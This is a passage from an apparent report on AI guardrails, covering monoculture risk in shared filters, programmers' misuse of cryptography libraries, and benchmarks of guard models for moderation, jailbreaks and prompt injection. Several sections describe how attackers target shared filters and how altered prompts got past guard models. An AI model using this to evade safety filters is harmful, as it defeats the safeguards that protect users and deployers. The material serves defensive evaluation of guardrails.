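| This firm uses its evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm gets a better hire with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 6.19 each, although they would have got 6.21 each if both had kept their evaluators. Economists compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey slower.

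The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. A firm that hires second, after a rival that used the algorithm, would rather use its own evaluator. If the two rankings put different people first, the evaluator's first choice is on average better than the algorithm's second choice. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either method. The firm would do better if both used evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates available. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, each firm does better by choosing it, but the two firms together do worse than if both used evaluators.

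The result depends on how the errors arise. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model, some algorithm causes the loss however accurate the evaluators are. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking, independence makes no difference. The losses they calculated are also small, about 4 percent in an example with three candidates, and 0.551 against 0.552 in one with three firms and four candidates. They could construct much worse cases by including candidates who cost a firm more than they contribute.

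Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, while the earlier paper is by Jon) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing their advice selfishly still get at least half the best achievable total, provided that no candidate has a negative value and every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the selfish firms have already taken candidates worth half the best total, the claim is true. Otherwise, more than half of that total is still available at each firm's turn, and a firm could expect to get its part by switching to the advice it would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well. The bound holds for any number of firms, but not if the advice can be arbitrarily misleading.

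The loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan found does not carry over to guardrails, because it arises when firms compete for the same candidates. If both firms in the model could hire the same person, each firm's result would depend only on its own ranking, and the more accurate algorithm would be better for both. Guardrails involve no such competition, since when one hospital's filter catches a dangerous message, another hospital still has just as many to catch.

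In the hundred-deployer example, each deployer has a good reason to switch to the shared filter, because switching cuts its own miss rate from 10 percent to 3 percent. But if all of them switch, the total expected harm under the square rule rises from 109 to 300. A deployer that counts only its own losses has no incentive to avoid that increase.

### Attackers' effort and the speed of repairs

A filter's miss rate depends partly on whether attackers choose to work on it. Suppose an attacker gains $1,000 for each deployer whose filter is broken, an in-house filter costs $2,000 to break, and a filter shared by a hundred deployers costs $50,000. An attacker seeking profit would not attack the in-house filters one at a time, because each attack would lose $1,000. Breaking the shared filter would bring a profit of $50,000, even though it is 25 times harder to break. To deter this attacker, the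 shared filter would have to cost more than $100,000 to break, and that threshold rises by $1,000 with each deployer that joins. In-house filters lose the protection of being small targets if a phrasing developed against a public filter also works on them.

*Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019) makes the same case for software, arguing that an attacker who can't rely on one general flaw must either plant a particular variant of a program for later use or steal copies of the existing variants and study them.

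*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known warning about software monoculture. By one count, Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. According to Geer and colleagues, the Nimda and Slammer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread fast because the next computer was very likely to be running the same software. Backup computers don't help against such an attack if they have the same flaw. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. Its publisher, a trade association, had warned against software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, but said the seven authors reached their conclusions independently.

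Schneier, one of the seven, later criticized the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators. He also thought that going from one system to two adds very little diversity, compared with the hundreds of varieties of South American potato. In the calculation above, a second vendor cuts expected harm nearly in half, but only because the two filters fail independently and are equally good. If the second is much worse, Schneier's objection applies. *Software Monoculture*, the version on his blog, adds that a network is roughly as secure as its least secure part, so variety can give an intruder more ways in.

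Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell (no relation to the Schneier of the 2003 report, whose name is spelled differently) had looked at this more closely for the US Air Force, which wanted nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Their workshop report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by the mistake that makes them possible:

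| Mistake | Effect of running the same software everywhere | Guardrail counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Someone set up the software badly | Helps, because experts can prepare one careful configuration | A badly chosen threshold, or a guard model that never sees the patient's question |
| The software itself has a flaw | Hurts, because one attack works on every machine | A phrasing that the guard model misses |
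| Machines trust each other too much | Helps somewhat, because with varied machines an intruder can start from the weakest | An AI agent that acts on another agent's output without checking it |

The participants believed that bad configuration was the most common weakness at the time, although they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform software and expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software next. To prepare for that, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory. Every copy did the same job, but an attack that relied on a particular memory address usually crashed the program instead of taking it over. A crash is still a problem where the system has to keep running,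 and the protection works only with some probability.

Randomising the layout gives each copy of a program a small secret that works like a key. Guard models have no such key, but a vendor could train several versions of a guard model and give different ones to different deployers. This defence would be much weaker if the same phrasings fooled every version, which may well happen because a jailbreak does not depend on exact numbers as a memory attack does.

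Sharing also helps defenders, because one repair can protect everyone. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that independent copies of the same program should watch for attacks together, so that the first copy to detect one warns the rest. Faster repair can outweigh the added harm from joint failure. If a shared filter's provider fixes a hole in one day and in-house teams take 30, the square rule gives 300 units of harm for the shared filter and 109 × 30 = 3,270 for the separate ones. The two harms are equal when the provider is about 2.8 times as fast as the in-house teams.

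But a repair protects only those who install it. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it exploited was six months old. Geer and colleagues noted that many home users did not know how to keep up, while the operators of critical systems were afraid to install patches casually. Microsoft was then releasing a mandatory patch about every six days. A hosted guardrail avoids this delay, but a faulty update can then reach every customer at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

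### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It examines three objections, mainly in hiring, and finds none decisive. Its replies are more convincing for hiring than for guardrails.

The most common objection to having every employer use the same algorithm is that someone it ranks low may find no job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. A candidate whom the first firm passes over can still get the next job, because the person ranked above her has taken the first. Separate algorithms can exclude people without being biased against them, even if one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 are. For example, someone whom every algorithm ranks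 second can lose every job to a different person. Separate algorithms also don't necessarily spread unemployment more evenly over time, since the same person can miss out year after year even when all the rankings reverse.

A guardrail has no limit on how many messages it can let through. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that sharing excludes more people when there is no such limit, giving the example of film awards, where nothing stops every jury from choosing the same actor. Suppose a harmless user tries ten chatbots, each with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The chance that all ten block her is one in 10^20 if their filters are independent, but one in 100 if they share a filter. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person, and suggest that shared training data and models make it more common.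 Separate filters would give a harmless user more chances to get a message through, but they would do the same for an attacker.

One objection about agency is that a single algorithm leaves people too little control, because they cannot learn from a rejection and do better at the next firm. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm responds to things people can change, such as education, and that the chance to apply many times mostly helps those with time and money. The opposite objection is that a single algorithm is too easy to game, since everyone can study the same target. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also game one firm among many, and that averaging several algorithms into one makes gaming harder.

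Gaming is the main problem for guardrails because an attacker has no alternative to it. A job applicant can instead become better at the job, and a well-designed test makes that option more attractive. Averaging the scores of several guard models may still help, unless one wording fools all of them. Suppose ten models each give an attack a score of 0.9, and the threshold for their average is 0.5. Lowering one model's score to zero only lowers the average to 0.81, so an attacker would have to lower five scores to zero to get through.

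The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that many independent algorithms contain more information than one algorithm of the same quality. In one model they discuss, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1 as the number of firms grows, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. They reply that real algorithms make correlated errors, that firms can profit by finding information their rivals lack, and that one shared algorithm can combine all the separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. The combined algorithm may be too expensive in practice, because someone has to build all the separate algorithms first.

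This objection also concerns learning over time. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, everyone who shares the same information may abandon it for good. Separate groups are less likely to all make this mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better option. They add that real platforms deliberately try out uncertain options, and that a few users who ignore the recommendations can supply the missing evidence.

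People have the same difficulty learning from a guardrail's mistakes, because when it blocks a kind of message, nobody finds out what would have happened if the message had gone through. If every hospital uses the same filter at the same threshold, a rule that is too strict can last for years without producing any evidence against it. Hospitals with different rules would produce that evidence, but only if they compared results. If a hospital runs its own copy of a guard model, other hospitals can learn from the model's mistakes only if that hospital chooses to report them.

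## Experiments with programmers who use security libraries

A component protects people only if programmers connect it correctly, and those programmers are rarely specialists. The calculations for the hundred deployers did not include this problem, since they used the same effectiveness for everyone who installs a shared filter. Researchers have studied the problem in cryptography by giving programmers a library and a task, then checking whether the finished code works and whether it is secure.

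### Five libraries for the same job

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues recruited 256 Python programmers through GitHub and randomly assigned each of them one of five libraries. PyCrypto and M2Crypto leave most choices to the programmer. The designers of cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl tried to simplify cryptography by making many of those choices in advance. Participants wrote code for an imaginary app for gathering evidence of pollution and human trafficking in places where users' devices might be seized. Just over half used a single secret key, which they had to generate, store in a password-protected file and use to encrypt a text. The rest used a public and private key pair and also had to check a certificate, a digital document used to verify a server's identity.

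Two reviewers graded each solution, and a working solution counted as secure only if every choice in it was acceptable. Participants produced 396 working solutions, covering about 64 percent of the tasks. They did best at encrypting text with a secret key. On that task, 85 percent of participants got their code to work and 70 percent of the working solutions were secure, so about 60 percent of participants wrote code that was both working and secure. Only 22 percent wrote a working certificate check, and none of those checks were secure.

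In 78 of the 396 working solutions, about one in five, the participant believed the code was secure when it was not. Such errors are dangerous because the programmer has no reason to check the code again. More experience with Python did not noticeably improve security.

Acar and colleagues also counted the errors in the secret-key tasks:

| Library | Users | Weak cipher | Weak mode | Fixed starting value | Home-made way of turning a password into a key |
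|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 41 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 11 |
| M2Crypto | 20 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| The three simpler libraries | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first three kinds of error come from the encryption task. (The starting value should be random, so that two copies of the same message look different once encrypted.) Users of the simpler libraries made none of these errors because the libraries left them little or nothing to choose. The last column comes from the storage task, where PyNaCl's 29 users made 17 of the 20 errors. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key, so its users had to find their own method, and many used a quick calculation that an attacker can repeat billions of times.

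Working solutions written with Keyczar were secure more often than those written with any other library, 18 out of 23. But Keyczar's 37 users had 91 tasks between them, so only a fifth of the tasks ended in code that was both working and secure. Its documentation was an 11-page report with a few abbreviated examples, and one participant called it "awful". Programmers who give up on such a library may well turn to PyCrypto, which participants found easier to use but which had the worst security results.

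### Examples that programmers copy

Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, the standard that AES replaced. Nine of them named the blog posts or Stack Overflow answers they had used, and these contained insecure code. At the time, the top search results for encryption with PyCrypto used DES, while those for M2Crypto used AES. No M2Crypto user picked a weak cipher.

An example mattered even more in an experiment with Rust, a programming language designed for safety. In *How Usable are Rust Cryptography APIs?*, Mindermann, Keck and Wagner (2018) gave 28 students up to 90 minutes to add encryption to a small program. The analysis excludes six students who tried to write their own cipher and failed. Of the other 22, half used ring, whose main developer wants it to be foolproof, and half used rust-crypto, whose developer puts power ahead of ease of use. Mindermann and colleagues expected the ring users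 to do better, but none of them finished. Four of the 11 rust-crypto users did, and all four had used the library's only encryption example, which happened to fit the task. The rust-crypto users who did not use the example did about as badly as the ring group. The rust-crypto group also had more experience with Rust, so the example may not explain the whole difference.

Most ring users ran out of time. The library's encryption function overwrote the original text, so the caller had to add the right amount of empty space beforehand and cut the result to length afterwards. The documentation did not explain every input, and some students passed the encryption key for an input that should have been empty.

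Every student who finished the task with rust-crypto used unauthenticated encryption, which hides a message but does not reveal whether someone has altered it. They didn't know this was a problem. The example used unauthenticated encryption too, and students who used it were more confident that their code was secure. They could not have made this mistake with ring, which offers only authenticated encryption. Acar and colleagues accepted some unauthenticated modes as secure, so their results could be worse under a standard that requires authentication.

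Example code that many people copy is a shared component that nobody can update centrally. When a library's maintainers fix a flaw, users can install the new version, but code they have already pasted into their programs stays as it was. Mindermann and colleagues advise maintainers to look after their examples as carefully as the security code itself.

### Asking for security

In both experiments, participants knew that their task involved encryption. In ordinary work, a programmer first has to notice that there is a security problem.

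In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to a working day to build a registration page for a social network. A website should add a different random value, called a salt, to each password and store only the output of a slow one-way function, so that a thief who copies the database has to guess each password separately, and each guess takes time. The researchers asked half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, which has a ready-made function for storing passwords. The others had to build the protection themselves or find a library for it.

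None of the ten students who were not asked to protect the passwords did so, although five of them had Spring's function available. Of the ten who were asked, four scored 6 out of 7 points, which corresponds to good industry practice, and three of those four had used Spring's function. The groups are too small to measure the function's benefit precisely. Not thinking about security was an obstacle, as well as lack of skill. In a pilot, some students who had not thought about it went back and fixed their code after reading the survey questions about password storage.

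Many students said that they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers. Asking for security made the freelancers much more likely to protect the passwords, but the protection was often weak. Excluding one freelancer who suspected a study, 13 of the 21 who were asked for security used some form of one-way function in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not. Even MD5 without a salt counted, though it is an outdated function that computers can calculate extremely fast. With the 6-point threshold used for the students, the numbers fall to 5 and 2.

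When a freelancer submitted code that left passwords unprotected, the researchers asked for secure storage. One freelancer called this "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes. Three others used Base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse. Freelancers who chose functions designed for storing passwords did much better, partly because bcrypt creates a salt automatically and PBKDF2 requires the caller to supply one. Of the 17 who chose other one-way functions, only three added a salt.

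These results suggest that if the imaginary hospital asks its programmers only for a working chatbot, they may deliver it without a guardrail, even if their software includes one they could have switched on.

### Small tasks, volunteers and no attackers

Acar and colleagues sent more than 52,000 unpaid invitations to get their 256 participants. They argue that the comparisons between libraries are still valid because any bias from volunteering affected every group. But people given Keyczar or M2Crypto were much more likely to drop out than those given PyCrypto, so those who finished with these two libraries may have been unusually skilled or patient. Misuse is also common in released software, so the errors are unlikely to be only a product of the experiments.

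The tasks took hours or days, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. A library that is slightly harder to learn could still be the better choice if it makes later updates easier, but these experiments would not show that. They may also understate the problems caused by programmers' knowledge going out of date, although the freelancers who still trusted MD5 are one example.

Nobody attacked the finished programs either. Reviewers checked them against a list of known errors, which can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find. In a programming contest described in the University of Maryland's *Human Factors for Computer Security Professionals*, teams submitted 866 working attacks against 94 programs. Simple mistakes were the least common type of problem, present in 21 percent of the projects, so telling programmers to be more careful would probably not have prevented most of the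 problems.

Participants also found their code through search engines and documentation. A programmer who gets code from an AI assistant may never open the documentation, so better documentation could matter less, or matter mainly because the assistant has learned from it.

### A bad call and a good call

In 2016 the computer scientists Matthew Green and Matthew Smith proposed ten principles for cryptography libraries. According to H-BRS's *Usable Crypto APIs*, a guideline from a German university of applied sciences, they include safe defaults, visible errors when someone uses the library incorrectly, and code that is easy to read and keep up to date. Two of the Python libraries show the difference:

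| | PyCrypto, used badly | cryptography.io, used well |
|---|---|---|
| Make a key | `key = b'8bytekey'` | `key = Fernet.generate_key()` |
| Encrypt | `DES.new(key).encrypt(text)` | `Fernet(key).encrypt(text)` |
| Source of the key | A phrase that someone typed | Random bits |
| Cipher | DES | AES |
| Repeated text | Identical blocks produce identical output | The same text produces different output each time |
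| Altered message | Decryption returns nonsense without an error | Decryption stops with an error |

Both versions run and produce output that looks random. A colleague reviewing the PyCrypto line can't see that it uses the weak ECB mode, because the programmer named no mode and ECB is the default. The cryptography.io line is just as short but omits nothing important.

The evidence is strongest for safe defaults. In *FluentCrypto*, Kafader and Ghafari (2021) asked eight developers to do the same tasks with the standard cryptography library of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and with a simpler layer on top of it. On the two encryption tasks, they completed 10 solutions with the standard library, 3 of them secure, and 15 with the simpler layer, all secure. However, Kafader and Ghafari were testing their own tool, and its default is the kind of unauthenticated encryption that the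 Rust students copied. A default protects everyone only if its designers chose well. Differing defaults also cause trouble when programmers combine libraries. In *Dazed and Confused*, Hazhirpasand, Nierstrasz and Ghafari (2021) examined 500 Stack Overflow questions and found that 63 were about getting two libraries to work together.

Visible errors seem to help too. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, built security advice into a cryptography library and tested it on 53 GitHub users. Of those warned about insecure code, 73 percent improved it. But a warning can appear only if the programmer calls the library, and the students who stored passwords in plain text never did. Green and Smith propose building cryptography into ordinary functions so that most programmers never have to deal with it directly. Naiakshina and colleagues found no framework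 that protected passwords by default.

Guardrail developers could apply the same rules. A chatbot framework could check every message unless someone turns the check off, and a function that checks replies could stop with an error when the patient's question is missing. If the guard model does not respond, the program could report a failure instead of treating the message as safe.

The rest of a guardrail is harder to simplify. The designers of an encryption library can choose AES for everyone, but a hospital that adopts a shared guardrail still has to set its own policy and threshold, and its programmers can get both wrong without seeing an error message.

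## Benchmarks of ready-made and custom guard models

Even when a hospital connects a guard model correctly, its protection depends on how well the model works. Researchers estimate this by running many guardrails on the same benchmark, a collection of labelled prompts, and counting the misses and false alarms. The results give a deployer some idea of how much accuracy it loses by using a ready-made guard model instead of asking a general AI model to do the checking or training a small model on its own rules.

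### A dispute over specialised products

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares five specialised products with six general models. A group at CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, ran the comparison in early 2025. They gave the general models a simple prompt: answer 1 if the question is harmful and 0 if it is benign. The test used 330 harmful questions, 330 harmless ones and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts. Half of a system's score came from avoiding false alarms, a quarter from catching direct harmful questions and a quarter from catching jailbreaks. A filter that never flagged anything would therefore score 0.5.

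| System | Direct questions caught | Jailbreaks caught | False alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
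| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(Mariaccia and colleagues appear to have swapped the headings of the two detection columns in their summary table. The headings here follow their results by category.)

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised products, although the gap between the weakest general model (0.825) and NeMo, the best product, was far smaller than the margin of error. NeMo was really a general model too, since it ran on GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard focus on jailbreaks, and their low scores come mostly from direct questions such as how to build a bomb. Mariaccia and colleagues defend testing them on such questions because real misuse filters face both kinds of prompt, but a deployer that bought one only to catch jailbreaks would care about its jailbreak score. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage because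 it did the initial labelling of the prompts.

In three of the 11 categories of direct questions, a specialised product caught more than any general model. NeMo led on disinformation and Lakera Guard on government decision-making, each by only two prompts out of 30. The gap was wider on harmful requests for expert advice. Llama Guard 4, which the group tested only on direct questions, caught 47 percent of these and Lakera Guard caught 43 percent, while the general models caught 3 to 30 percent. With so few prompts, these figures are rough. The result on expert advice is still relevant to a hospital, because whether medical advice is harmful depends on rules that a one-line prompt does not contain.

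The same centre later ran a larger test and reached a different conclusion. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers and also measured delay and cost. It tested content moderation, jailbreak detection and prompt injection detection separately. Prompt injection is text that tries to override the instructions a deployer has given its model.

| Task | System | Type | Caught | False alarm rate | Delay |
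|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating questions | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| | Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s |
| | PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s |
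| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s |
| | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s |

On content moderation, the best specialised models caught about as much as the best general ones, and the typical specialised model was about five times as fast. General models did better on jailbreaks, where every dedicated detector had a false alarm rate above 25 percent. Two dedicated detectors led on prompt injection, but that comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models because they were prompted to look for harm, with no mention of injection.

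### Why the results changed

The change comes partly from the choice of products, since the 2025 test left out Qwen3Guard and most of the other guard models that did well in 2026. Llama Guard 4 was mediocre in both tests, catching about 63 percent of direct harmful questions in the first and 70 percent in the second. Waibl and colleagues also ran each specialised system only on the task it was built for, so a jailbreak detector could no longer lose points on ordinary questions. The 2026 results for content moderation therefore show that a specialised model can match a general one. They don't show that specialised models are reliably good, since Google's ShieldGemma-2B is also specialised and caught 18 percent.

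The false alarm rates also measure different things. Some prompts put a harmless question inside a jailbreak, such as a request for a recipe wrapped in an elaborate role-play. Mariaccia and colleagues left these prompts out of their score because people disagree about how a filter should treat them, whereas Waibl and colleagues count blocking one as a false alarm. GPT-4's 1.5 percent and GPT-5.2's 15.9 percent are therefore not comparable. Lakera Guard's 81.9 percent would be much less of a problem for a bank, which might be happy to block every message that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. A creative writing site could hardly use such a filter.

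Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, unsafe and controversial. It scores 94.9 percent when controversial messages count as harmful, but 82.3 percent if the deployer lets them through.

The false alarm rates near zero are imprecise because each comes from only 300 clearly harmless prompts. A system that makes no mistakes on 300 prompts could still have a true rate of up to 1.3 percent, which would mean about 1,300 false alarms a month for the imaginary hospital with 100,000 monthly messages. As calculated earlier, the hospital needs a rate of about 0.045 percent for half its alarms to be real. To be 95 percent confident that a filter is that good, the hospital would have to test it on about 6,700 harmless messages and see no false alarms.

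### General products on specialised rules

Both benchmarks used broad lists of harms, such as hate speech and weapons, but many deployers also have to enforce rules from their own industry. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and human resources. For each rule, AI models with few safeguards wrote examples that broke it and similar examples that complied. The paper then tested 19 ready-made guardrails on these examples.

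They report F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and people often multiply the result by 100. The score is high only if both quantities are high. On social media rules, the average precision was 0.70 and the average recall 0.48, and a guardrail with exactly those figures would have an F1 of 57. For comparison, half of the examples in this benchmark are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 67.

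| Guardrail | Private messaging | Finance | Law | GDPR (EU privacy law) | Writing code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o used as a guardrail | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 22.0 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 16.9 | 0.3 | 59.1 |
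| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

An off-the-shelf model can do well on specialised rules, since Granite Guardian scored 90 on finance. But on finance only six of the 19 guardrails beat the 67 that comes from flagging everything, and none beat the equivalent score on code. Performance varies so widely that ready-made guardrails can hardly be treated as a single option.

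Microsoft's service, which scored zero on finance, seems to cover a short list of harms well and little else. In a single run by Waibl and colleagues, it caught 90 percent of hate speech and self-harm prompts and 93 percent of sexual content, but only 13 percent of prompts about violating privacy and 7 percent of those about cyberattacks. A deployer that reads only an overall score could buy a filter that doesn't catch the harms it needs to block.

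A guard model's score on ordinary examples is also a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five of the strongest guardrails had all caught, then altered them to get past a filter. The altered versions got past IBM's larger Granite Guardian 93 percent of the time and WildGuard, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, 20 percent of the time, although the two models had broadly similar scores on unaltered examples.

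AI models wrote the test examples, most of the policies come from Western institutions, and some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company. None of the eight fields is health care. These results show that the hospital must test a guard model on its own rules, but not which model it should pick.

### Training a small model on the rules

A deployer with enough examples can train its own guard model. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest public evidence, from a study of AI agents that use websites. An agent might have to buy a cake without ordering alcohol or going over budget. The researchers collected 733 records of agents' actions and 2,195 rules, and paired them to make about 60,000 examples, each labelled as a violation or not. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to read a rule and a list of actions and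 give a one-word verdict.

| Model | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B (the trained model) | 90.1% | 22.5 ms |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 69.0% | 25.6 ms |
| Gemma-3-12B, general | 89.6% | 51.3 ms |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general | 90.5% | 305 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4, general | 89.8% | 1,238 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.4% | 175 ms |

Training raised the small model's accuracy by 21 points, to about the level of much larger general models. Its main advantage over Gemma-3-12B, which anyone can download and use without further training, was speed. Llama Guard 4 scored 42.4 percent, the same as a filter that labels every example a violation, since 42.4 percent of the examples are violations. Llama Guard 4 was built to recognise dangerous content, not harmless rule violations such as buying two cakes.

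To check whether a custom model would only memorise its training material, Wen and colleagues trained it on four of five types of website and tested it on the fifth. Average accuracy was 93.3 percent on the familiar types and 90.8 percent on the new one. The drop was small, but the new websites came from the same simulated environment, and GPT-4o had drafted all the rules. Real company rules, written by several departments over ten years, would probably be a harder test.

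An AI model assigned most of the labels, and people who checked 287 examples agreed with 89.8 percent of them. When a model scores around 90 percent, its apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels. In a simulation where PolicyGuard checked each action before the agent took it, the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10 to 16 percent, so the agent still failed or broke a rule on most tasks.

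### A shared model that reads each deployer's policy

A deployer can choose a middle option between buying a fixed filter and training one, which is to use a shared model that reads the deployer's written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A hospital, for example, might write a policy that allows general facts about a drug but flags any reply that tells a patient how much to take. Its software sends the model the whole policy with each text to check. The model reasons in writing about how the rules apply and then gives a conclusion. The hospital's software uses that conclusion to select an action, such as blocking the reply or sending it to a nurse. If the model makes a mistake, staff can read its reasoning, find the sentence in the policy that caused the mistake and rewrite it the same day.

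OpenAI trained the internal model behind this approach by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts, so it learned to apply policies in general, not just one. The public version comes in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger one fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and deployers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort to trade accuracy against delay. Both sizes work properly only with OpenAI's message format, which is a possible source of error.

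In its own tests, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. Both sizes beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, though gpt-5-thinking did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. Waibl and colleagues tested the smaller version on content moderation, where it caught 89.0 percent of harmful questions with no false alarms and took about half a second. The general model it was built from caught 62 percent and often gave no verdict. Qwen3Guard caught more and was faster, but the test covered standard harms, for which a deployer hardly needs its own policy.

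gpt-oss-safeguard is sometimes less accurate than a classifier trained on many examples, and it takes too much time and computing power to run on everything. Internally, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only messages on sensitive topics to the reasoning model. Sometimes the reasoning model runs while the user is already reading the reply, and the system intervenes afterwards if necessary. A hospital could do the same by running a fast shared filter first and having the reasoning model apply the hospital's own policy to whatever the filter flags, but messages the filter misses would never be checked against that policy.

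### Whether these models follow the policy

A model that takes a policy as input may still ignore it and rely on what it learned in training about harmful text. Evaluators can test for this by changing only the policy.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested models on examples that broke a rule, after deleting only that rule from the list so that the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to read deployers' rules, gave the new correct answer in 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size without that training, did so in 64 percent, and in 82 percent when it reasoned first. These rates may overstate the ability of a model that seldom flags anything, since it would call the examples safe with or without the rule. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent, apparently because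 it had learned where violated rules tend to appear in the list as well as what they mean.

The same weakness appears with images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) matches 265 images with an average of 7.5 sets of rules each. A photograph of a naked body, for example, might be allowed under the rules for medical teaching but forbidden under those for a family site. The paper scores models on pairs of questions that share an image but have different right answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that ignores the rules scores zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guardrail, had an F1 of 59 on the individual questions but a pair score of only 3. Llama Guard 4 had a pair score of about 2, GPT-5.4 about 46 and Gemini 3 Flash about 51. The paper's own model, trained on such pairs, reached 72 and answered in a sixth of a second, compared with six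 seconds for Gemini.

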